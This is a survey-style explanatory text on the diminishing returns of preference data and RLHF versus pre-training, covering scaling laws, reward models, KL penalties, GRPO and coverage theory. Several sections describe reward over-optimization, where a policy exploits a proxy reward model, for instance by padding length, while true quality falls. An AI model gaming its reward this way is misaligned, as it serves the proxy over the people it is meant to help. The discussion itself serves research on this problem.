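# Diminishing returns of preference data, and how far the base model limits what post-training can achieve

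## The two stages of training and how their returns are measured

A large language model is a computer program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the step. Developers train the model in two stages. In pre-training, they fit it to a very large body of text to produce the base model. In post-training, they adjust the base model, using example answers, human judgments and automatically checked problems, until it answers questions and follows instructions.

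Both stages use data and computing power (compute for short, counted in arithmetic operations), and every developer has limited amounts of both. So it matters how soon adding more to each stage stops being worthwhile, and whether more post-training can make up for a weaker base model. Answers are hard to compare because researchers usually measure the two stages in different units.

### Pre-training

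In pre-training, the model predicts the next token of text from the web, books and code. In *Lecture 1* of his course on post-training, Lambert puts the usual amount at 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens, which laboratories filter from a pool 10 to 20 times larger. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

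The standard measure of success is the pre-training loss, or log-perplexity. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the next token in text kept out of training, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14%.

A base model continues text. Lambert illustrates this with an unfinished sentence: "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same base model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. The fact was already in the base model, and post-training changed the form of the answer. *LIMA*, a 2023 paper that Lambert quotes, presents a strong version of this view, that models acquire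 nearly all their knowledge and capabilities in pre-training and alignment teaches them which format to use. Much of the dispute is about whether this holds for harder tasks.

### Post-training

The pattern for post-training comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI built on its base model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the steps in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

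They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. SFT uses the same arithmetic as pre-training but on different text. About 40 contractors wrote answers to prompts (the text a user submits), and the training set contained about 13,000 prompts.

Next they collected preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt with a label for the better one. Contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 pairs. The set covered 33,000 prompts. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that comparisons are used because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. These labels are only relative, so the chosen answer may still be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that labelers sometimes reward confidence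 in a wrong answer. Two reasonable labelers can also disagree.

From the pairs, developers fit a reward model, which reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single score $r(x,y)$. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes as the default for this purpose. It sets the probability that a labeler prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ at

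$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Training minimizes the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs to find the scores that make the observed labels most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this is ordinary logistic regression on differences in reward. The formula uses only these differences, so adding 100 to every score would not change the probabilities or the loss.

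Then comes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) proper. The policy, which is the model in training, writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts here and needed no human labels for them. The policy $\pi$ does not simply maximize the score. It maximizes

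$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this step. (Most papers write β for the weight λ. The scaling law below has a β of its own.) The second term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is zero if nothing has changed. If every answer that the policy now writes is ten times as likely as it used to be, it is about 2.3. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment: a policy that strays far enough will find answers that score well and that people dislike. A larger λ, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* sets out, holds the policy closer to where it began,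 and a smaller one gives it more room to chase reward. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), pursues the same objective by training the policy on the pairs directly, with no separate reward model.

For some tasks, a program can check the answer, so no one needs to model human judgment. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named this variant reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in *Tülu 3*. They kept the objective above but replaced the reward model with a checker that gives a fixed reward (10, in their runs) for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. Their roughly 30,000 prompts came from grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics, and instructions with a constraint that a short program can test. They also tried adding the reward model's score to the checker's, but the results were noisier, and they dropped it.

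Post-training recipes have grown since 2022. Lambert (2026) writes in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that large-scale reinforcement learning became the centerpiece in 2025 with DeepSeek R1. In 2026, several developers began training many specialist models and merging them into one by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The ingredients are still SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, though their order and the number of rounds vary.

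### The pre-training scaling law

How much does more pre-training buy? The best-known answer is a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts performance from model size, data or compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the loss as

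$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

with $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The constant $E$ is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is not fully predictable. The term with $N$ is the cost of having a finite model, and the term with $D$ is the cost of having trained it on finite data. The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

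Pre-training also has steeply diminishing returns. Since $10^{-0.28}$ is about 0.52, each tenfold increase in data roughly halves the data term. For Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test their law, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, of which 0.16 is the data term. Ten times the data would lower the loss by 0.08, and a hundred times would lower it by 0.12.

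The fitted constants are uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colors of a published chart and refitted the formula, getting a β of 0.37 and an $E$ of 1.82. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. With the new constants, a tenfold increase in data removes 57% of the data term, a larger share than before, but the term is smaller at Chinchilla's scale, so loss falls by about 0.04 instead of 0.08. The estimated benefit of more data therefore changes by a factor of two depending on the fit, even with hundreds of clean experiments and a single unit of measurement. The shape of the formula has held up better. *Skaling* (2026), which proposes a successor, still uses it as the baseline, and on one full set of training runs the old form explains 99.5% of the variance,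 compared with 99.8% for the new one.

### Finding a common unit

If both stages of training have diminishing returns, the claim that post-training "plateaus faster" compares how quickly their returns diminish. That comparison requires a common unit, which the usual curves for the two stages don't have.

Reward-model accuracy is the share of held-out pairs on which the reward model scores the labeler's preferred answer higher. Random guessing gives 50%, and the ceiling depends on how much people disagree. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues reached 72.4%, while their labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If labelers judge independently, that agreement rate implies a best possible accuracy between 73% and 84%. An accuracy curve that flattens in this range may reflect noise in the labels, which would make it poor evidence of how much the policy could still improve.

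Reward is a worse measure. It has no natural zero (Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the contractors' answers averaged zero), and a point from one reward model is not equivalent to a point from another. Training also directly pushes reward up, so it tends to rise regardless of what else changes. Even with a checker in place of a reward model, Lambert and colleagues found that higher reward on the training problems did not guarantee a higher average across their benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. In their final 8-billion-parameter model, training with the checker, which was the last step, raised the score on grade-school mathematics from 84.3% to 87.6% and the overall average from 64.4 to 64.8.

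Loss can even get worse while human ratings improve. Ouyang and colleagues made sixteen passes through the data during SFT. The loss on held-out example answers got worse after the first pass, but further passes kept improving human ratings.

That leaves the benchmark score. For tasks with checkable answers the usual forms are pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is right, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate both by drawing $n$ answers per problem (200 in their case), counting the $c$ correct ones, and averaging over problems the quantity

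$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. A problem with 2 correct answers in 200 has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@100 of 75%, so the two measures can differ widely for the same model. Codex, the programming model Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. Training that only makes a model reliable on problems it already solves occasionally will raise pass@1 a lot but barely change pass@100.

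Benchmark scores also rise unevenly. As Chen and colleagues made their models larger, the loss fell along a smooth power law, while the pass rate followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 93.5% on grade-school mathematics both before and after reinforcement learning, which reflects the limits of the test more than those of the method.

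A fair comparison therefore uses the gain in one downstream score per tenfold increase in compute or data. It scales one stage while holding the other fixed, uses the same score for both, and starts from a similar part of each curve. A tenfold increase still costs more in one stage than in the other, so a stage that gains less per tenfold increase can gain more per dollar. Many companies could afford to go from 33,000 labeled prompts to 330,000, but far fewer could afford to go from 1.4 trillion pretraining tokens to 14 trillion.

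### Behaving well and reasoning well

The choice of score also depends on what post-training is for, and "aligned" can refer to separate goals. Ouyang and colleagues call a model aligned if it does what its user intends, which they spell out as being helpful, honest and harmless. In discussions of post-training, the word can also cover reasoning well, such as getting a proof or a program right. Labelers preferred the answers of the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, on a set of prompts in which open-ended writing and brainstorming made up more than half. This result concerns behavior and is not evidence that the smaller model could reason better. RLHF also lowered scores on some standard tests of reading and translation, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax" and could largely undo by mixing pre-training text back in. Preference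 data might stop improving behavior long before reinforcement learning stops improving mathematical ability, or the other way round, and a single curve for "alignment" would hide the difference.

### The three claims

With the terms fixed, the claims under examination are these:

1. More preference data or reinforcement learning stops helping sooner than more pre-training does.
2. Post-training cannot give a small model the reasoning of a much larger one.
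3. Developers should divide a fixed compute budget between the stages accordingly.

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct claim about diminishing returns, that RLHF "scales less efficiently than pretraining". Its experiments start from a model that has already had SFT and score it on benchmarks, whereas the pre-training law it cites for comparison, from Hoffmann and colleagues, is in units of loss. The conclusion may well be right, but it relies on comparing benchmark scores with loss, the difference in units described above.

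The claim about small models concerns reasoning, so human preference ratings cannot settle it. The claim also needs a stated measure, pass@1 or pass@k, and a stated training method, because training a small model on its own checked attempts is different from training it to copy a stronger model's solutions.

The claim about budgets does not necessarily follow from the other two. A stage that levels off early may also be cheap to take to that point, and a developer would then want to fund it that far before spending the rest of the budget elsewhere.

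## Theory: why returns should fall and why the starting model matters

Developers use the KL penalty because if they optimize a policy too hard against its reward model, its answers get worse while the reward score keeps rising. Researchers call this reward over-optimization, and it is one reason to expect the gains from preference training to run out.

### Over-optimizing a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels for all the measurements they needed would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead and treated its score as the true reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model, trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on those labels, and optimized a policy against the smaller models while tracking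 the true reward.

They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged: it writes $n$ answers to each prompt, and only the answer with the highest score counts. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in true reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b' \log d).$$

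(These constants are α and β in the paper, but the pre-training law above already uses those letters.) For small $d$ the best-of-$n$ gain is about $ad$, so true reward first rises in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The negative term grows faster than $ad$, so the curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, where the gain is half of what the initial slope would give, and returns to zero at $d = a/b$.

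For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is exactly $\log n - (n-1)/n$. A thousand samples correspond to about 5.9 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), and 60,000 to about 10. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still held when they tested it up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

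They interpret the constants through Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Part of a reward model's error is noise, so picking high-scoring answers partly means picking answers that were overrated by chance. Noise lowers $a$, but if it were the only problem, true reward would still rise whenever the score did. The decline comes mainly from answers that no longer resemble the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, a policy can keep adding length well after the extra length has stopped helping. This mismatch determines most of $b$, which shrank smoothly as the reward models got larger.

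They found no equally clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the true reward and reduced over-optimization. Four passes through the same comparisons gave no improvement over one, but four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

They also compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The larger policy started with a higher true reward and gained less from optimization, and both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

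The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO-style methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the true reward, and found that the formula fits these methods too.

### A law for the number of comparisons

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives the missing formula for the effect of data. It models preference training as picking a good answer from a list of $n$. Each answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The training data are $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers, chosen without knowing the rewards or the later prompt.

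The base policy chooses among the relevant answers without regard to reward, so it earns $\mu$ on average. The trained policy can use the comparisons, but its KL divergence from the base policy cannot exceed $K$. Its gain $\Delta$ is its average reward minus $\mu$. The probability $p$ stands for how well comparisons carry over between prompts. If $p$ is close to 1, nearly every comparison helps with every prompt.

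Whatever method turns the comparisons into a policy,

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof derives one limit from $K$ and one from $M$, and the smaller of them applies.

For the limit from $K$, start with the base policy. Its reward $R$ is an ordinary draw from the normal distribution, so for any $t > 0$ the average of $e^{t(R-\mu)}$ is at most $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. A standard inequality restricts how far an average can move when one distribution replaces another: the new average of a quantity $f$ is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the old average of $e^f$. Setting $f = t(R-\mu)$ gives $t\Delta \le K + t^2\sigma^2/2$, or

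$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This is true for every $t$, and the right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This is the square-root rise that Gao and colleagues observed.

For the limit from $M$, note that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those earns $\mu$ on average. Of the compared answers, at most $2pM$ on average are relevant to a new prompt. Even with perfect knowledge of their rewards, a policy could do no better than take the best. Let $Z$ be the amount by which the best one exceeds $\mu$, or zero if none does. Then $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R_i-\mu)}$ over the relevant compared answers, so its average is at most $(1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. Taking logarithms (and using Jensen's inequality, by which $e$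 to the power of an average is at most the average of the exponentials) gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2},$$

and the best choice of $t$ turns the right side into $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

In this argument, returns fall even without labeling errors, because very good answers are rare in a normal distribution. More comparisons give the policy more candidates to choose from, but each new candidate is less likely than the last to beat the best one so far.

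Suppose $p = 0.01$ and $K$ is large enough not to matter. The gain is then at most 3.26σ with 10,000 comparisons, 3.90σ with 100,000, and 4.45σ with 1,000,000. The first tenfold increase raises the limit by 0.64σ and the second by 0.55σ. This value of $p$ is only an illustration, since Aouad and colleagues do not estimate $p$ for real data.

They also show that a policy can get close to the limit. It uses the $M$ comparisons to rank about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers completely (141 answers for 10,000 comparisons), then picks the highest-ranked answer that is relevant to the prompt. The square root only halves the logarithm, so for large $M$ this method comes within a factor of about 1.4 of the upper limit. The same holds for noisy labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, although noise can make the guarantee much weaker for small datasets.

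The law also implies that the budget $K$ should grow in step with $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks over-optimization for no gain. With $p = 0.01$ and 100,000 comparisons, $\log(pM)$ is 6.9 nats, about as far as best-of-$n$ moves the policy with 2,700 samples. With ten times the data, the budget should grow by 2.3 nats.

The model explains why gains level off, but not why true reward eventually falls. In the lower-bound proof, the proxy reward for each answer is its expected true reward given the comparisons, so a larger $K$ never lowers the average true reward. The decline must therefore come from real reward models falling short of this proxy, for example by giving too much weight to length.

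Under this law, returns to preference data fall more slowly than returns to pre-training text, if we compare the gain from each tenfold increase in data with the gain from the one before. In the example above, the second tenfold increase in comparisons adds 86% as much reward as the first. Under the pre-training law of Hoffmann and colleagues, each tenfold increase in text lowers the loss by only about half as much as the one before. However, reward and loss are measured in different units.

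The law is more informative about the base model, because both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ describe the distribution of answers available before preference training. In the example, a million comparisons can move the policy at most four or five standard deviations up that distribution, while a better base model moves the whole distribution.

### How well the law fits

Aouad and colleagues tested the law by repeating the earlier design at a larger scale. They trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated the answers. Each training prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000.

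They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average true reward that best-of-$n$ reached at any $n$. They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the same answers to approximate the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For each setting, they tried several functions of $M$, fitting ten results with a constant plus a multiple of each function. The table gives the share of variance that each function explained ($R^2$) in five of the ten settings.

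| Reward model | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 1.7B | noisy | tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4B | exact | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root, but they hardly separate $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. For the two larger reward models with exact labels, the tests favored $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest reward model the difference was not statistically significant, and with noisy labels (a third of which differed from the exact ones) $\log M$ fitted slightly better. The two forms predict nearly the same gain from the next tenfold increase in data. The choice matters more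 for longer extrapolations, because every tenfold increase adds the same amount under $\log M$ but less than the one before under $\sqrt{\log M}$.

The fit leaves two constants free, so it tests the shape of the law but not the size of the limit. True rewards were not quite normally distributed for the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, so the shape seems to hold even when the theory's assumptions are not exactly met. However, the "true reward" is another model's score, and the experiment includes no human judgments.

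Aouad and colleagues also trained no policy. Best-of-$n$ and tilting both select among answers that the reference model already writes. Developers can collect new comparisons on the improved policy's answers, but the theory does not cover such data. Gao and colleagues estimated how much these new comparisons could add. Splitting the total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, adds $b'd\log k$ to their formula. They assumed constant coefficients and distances that add up across stages, and did not test the prediction.

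### Reinforcement learning needs a first success

A program that checks answers removes most of the problem of an imperfect reward model. But the policy can still learn only from problems it sometimes solves. Learning therefore depends on the base model's coverage, which is roughly how much probability it gives to good answers.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for training with verifiable rewards. For each problem, it samples a group of $G$ answers from the policy and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It then makes better-than-average answers more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely. If the answers are all wrong or all right, every reward equals the average and the group produces no update.

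Let $q$ be the chance that the base model solves the problem in one attempt. A group of 16 attempts contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-q)^{16}$, which is 56% for $q = 0.05$ and 0.16% for $q = 0.0001$. At $q = 0.0001$, the model would need 10,000 attempts, on average, for each correct answer.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the exact size of the update. If $c$ of the $G$ answers are correct, GRPO moves the policy away from the wrong answers and toward the right ones with weight

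$$\frac{\sqrt{c\,(G-c)}}{G}.$$

In a group of 16 answers, the weight is 0.5 when eight are correct, 0.24 when one is correct and zero when none are. Problems that the policy solves about half the time therefore give the strongest signal.

Empty updates can be common even on easy material. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports that when a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on grade-school mathematics in groups of four answers, 69% of 800 logged groups were all right or all wrong, and so produced no update. The paper also shows that these updates are zero because the method subtracts the group's average reward. If each correct answer instead counts as +1 and each wrong one as −1, a group of failures still pushes the policy away from the answers it tried. On average that push raises $q$, but its strength is proportional to how much a small change in the policy affects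 $q$, and that effect is tiny when correct answers are very unlikely. This alternative therefore recovers some information from failures but still needs coverage.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested the dependence directly by varying how likely a model was to produce a chosen quotation before reinforcement learning began. When only the complete quotation was rewarded, the starting probability strongly affected the outcome, and models that almost never produced the quotation did not learn it. The same thing happened with a competition mathematics problem for which the model almost never sampled the full chain of reasoning.

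A low initial $q$ may rise during training. *TailSFT* (2026) points out that practice on easier problems may carry over to harder ones, and that the initial success rate determines only the signal available before that happens. Experiments that compare pass@k before and after training can measure how much this adds.

The KL penalty ties the policy to its starting point in another way. The policy that maximizes reward minus λ times the KL divergence is

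$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

An answer with zero starting probability stays at zero, but the final probability of any other answer depends heavily on λ. Suppose one correct answer has a starting probability of one in a million and earns a reward of 1, while every other answer earns 0. Its ideal final probability is about 2% with λ = 0.1 and 99.8% with λ = 0.05. A weak penalty therefore allows a very large change, and the difficulty is finding the answer.

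*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) measures how hard a good answer is to find using a coverage coefficient. This is the largest ratio, over all answers, of an answer's probability under the best policy to its probability under the base model. Informally, it is the number of answers one must draw from the base model before a good one turns up by chance.

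In principle, an algorithm that explores deliberately can succeed with a number of reward checks that does not depend on this coefficient. Its computation does depend on the coefficient, because any algorithm in this framework must draw a number of samples at least on the order of the coefficient, unless a strong KL penalty has already limited how much the best policy can differ from the base model. Reinforcement learning therefore requires a lot of computation when coverage is poor, even if it uses feedback perfectly. The theorem covers a simplified class of policies, roughly equivalent to training only a network's last layer.

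The number of attempts needed grows quickly as solutions get longer. If a proof has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, a complete attempt succeeds about once in 70,000 tries. With a checker for each step, the model could retry only the failed step and would need about 63 step attempts in total. Foster and colleagues prove, under additional assumptions, that exploring step by step has a version of this advantage.

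Good coverage does not guarantee fast learning, either. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes answers more likely in proportion to their reward. The paper proves that the policy's coverage can become exponentially worse than the base model's during training, with or without a KL penalty, which makes further progress exponentially slow. The proof does not show that this happens in typical runs.

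### How pre-training creates coverage

If reinforcement learning depends on coverage, much of the value of pre-training may lie in providing it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, make this precise. Let $\pi_D$ be the distribution of answers in the training data and $\hat\pi$ the trained model. They define

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim \pi_D}\!\left[\frac{\pi_D(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

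the share of the data's answers that the model makes at least $N$ times too unlikely. Lower is better. They prove that a low value is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ sampling to do about as well as the answers in the data.

Pre-training loss is related to coverage, but it averages over all the data, while coverage depends on the answers to which the model gives very little probability. In a simple bound that connects the two, about $e^{\mathrm{KL}/\varepsilon}$ samples are enough to get within ε of the success rate in the data, where KL is the divergence of the model from the data over whole answers. This bound is too loose to be useful in practice, because small errors on each token add up over a long answer. A total divergence of only 5 nats with ε = 0.1 gives more than $10^{21}$ samples.

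The main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* explains why models do much better than that. Because the loss is logarithmic, giving an answer a probability $N$ times too low adds at least $\log N$ to the loss. A model that did this to many training answers could not have the best overall fit. Next-token prediction therefore improves coverage as a by-product, and coverage can improve with more data at a rate that does not get worse as answers get longer.

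Coverage can get worse even as loss falls. On a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that divergence from the data kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. The checkpoint with the lowest divergence had a worse pass@N than one chosen by a method designed for coverage. A developer who stops pre-training at the best loss might therefore end up with a worse starting point for reinforcement learning.

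The theorem assumes that some model in the class being trained matches the data exactly, and that the data contain good answers to the task with reasonable probability. So more text that never covers a kind of problem would not help with it. The proofs concern best-of-$N$, and the link to algorithms such as GRPO is, in the paper's words, "less well understood".

### How much information a reward carries

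Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that reinforcement learning also gives the model very little information for its compute. In pre-training, the model can learn from every token. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, and each token still supplies about 3 bits once the model can predict most of the text.

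In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model writes a whole attempt and receives at most one bit of information. Attempts by early reasoning models ran to more than 10,000 tokens, and Ord estimates more than a million for the longest agent tasks. He concludes that the information available per unit of compute is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times lower than in pre-training.

One bit is the maximum, for tasks that the policy solves half the time. If it succeeds with probability $q$, the average information in the outcome is

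$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

This is 0.29 bits at $q = 0.05$ and 0.0015 bits at $q = 0.0001$. A weak base model therefore gets even less information from each episode, which is another form of the coverage problem.

The figure of 3 bits for pre-training is generous because it includes the unpredictability of text itself. With Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, Chinchilla's loss is only 0.25 nats (about 0.36 bits) per token above that of an ideal predictor. Using 0.36 bits instead of 3 shrinks the gap by a factor of about eight, but it is still a factor of thousands for episodes of 10,000 tokens.

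Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* uses this argument to predict when LoRA (low-rank adaptation) should work well. LoRA freezes a model and trains a small add-on instead, whose size depends on its rank. If reinforcement learning supplies few bits, even a tiny add-on should have room for them. In one experiment, about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each supplied at most 320,000 bits, while the smallest add-on had 3 million parameters. Training that add-on worked as well as training the full model. In supervised fine-tuning on larger datasets, small add-ons did worse than full training.

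A small amount of information can still improve a model a lot. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) used reinforcement learning to train 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's score on grade-school mathematics rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 parameters reached 83%. Some of this gain may come from answer format, since the untrained model scores 88% in the paper's other evaluation. But the average score on six mathematics benchmarks also rose, from 40.3 to 50.1. Training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2.

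Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of information in each training signal. A reward directly reflects whether the answer was right, while a worked example mixes the useful steps with incidental wording, and the model has to learn both. The result also fits the view that the base model already had most of the ability, because 26 bytes cannot hold much mathematics.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, extends this reply to pre-training. Every reward bit is relevant to the task being trained, unlike most of the bits in web text. That would explain why reinforcement learning can produce large gains within tens or hundreds of steps. The essay still accepts that a few bits can make only a small change, and that the policy has to start with a workable success rate. It gives this as the reason for "mid-training",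 in which developers continue next-token prediction on text that resembles the target task before reinforcement learning.

Ord acknowledges that bits differ in value, that one bit per episode is a ceiling and not a measure of what the model learns, and that rewards for partial success could raise that ceiling. A low ceiling alone does not show diminishing returns, because a process can be inefficient at a constant rate. Returns would fall if each episode required more computation, and there are signs of that. Solutions to one set of competition problems averaged about 12,000 tokens in DeepSeek-R1's first version and 23,000 in the May 2025 version, which roughly halves the maximum information per token.

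Ord guesses that reinforcement learning can still take a model very far on the tasks it trains on, but that the gains would be narrower, with fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared when developers scaled up pre-training.

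## Experiments with more preference data

"More RLHF data" can mean more labeled comparisons, which improve the reward model, or more prompts for training the policy, which need no new labels because the reward model scores the responses. In experiments, adding comparisons usually keeps helping, though slowly, while adding prompts stops helping early.

### What a doubling of comparisons buys

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Each doubling of the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the reward model's size raised it by about 1.8. A reward model starts out as a pre-trained language model, so part of the gain from size comes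 from pre-training.

Disagreement among labelers limits these gains. In this project, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on all the data, was already approaching the accuracy of a single person.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in conversations. They trained reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters at Anthropic, and accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of both the amount of data and the model size. The √log M law of Aouad and colleagues predicts similarly slow growth, but in the reward of the chosen answers rather than in accuracy.

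*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models of that name, describes a far larger collection of 1.4 million comparisons by Meta's own annotators, which Meta combined with 1.5 million from public sets. As weekly batches came in, Meta trained reward models of several sizes on the growing collection, and accuracy had "not yet plateaued" at the end. The final reward model for helpfulness still agreed with the annotators on only 63.2% of Meta's own helpfulness pairs. Agreement was 80.7% where the annotator had called one answer significantly better, and 54.7% where the difference was negligible or uncertain. Meta assumed that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model translates directly into a better chat model, but the policy experiments below give some reason to doubt that.

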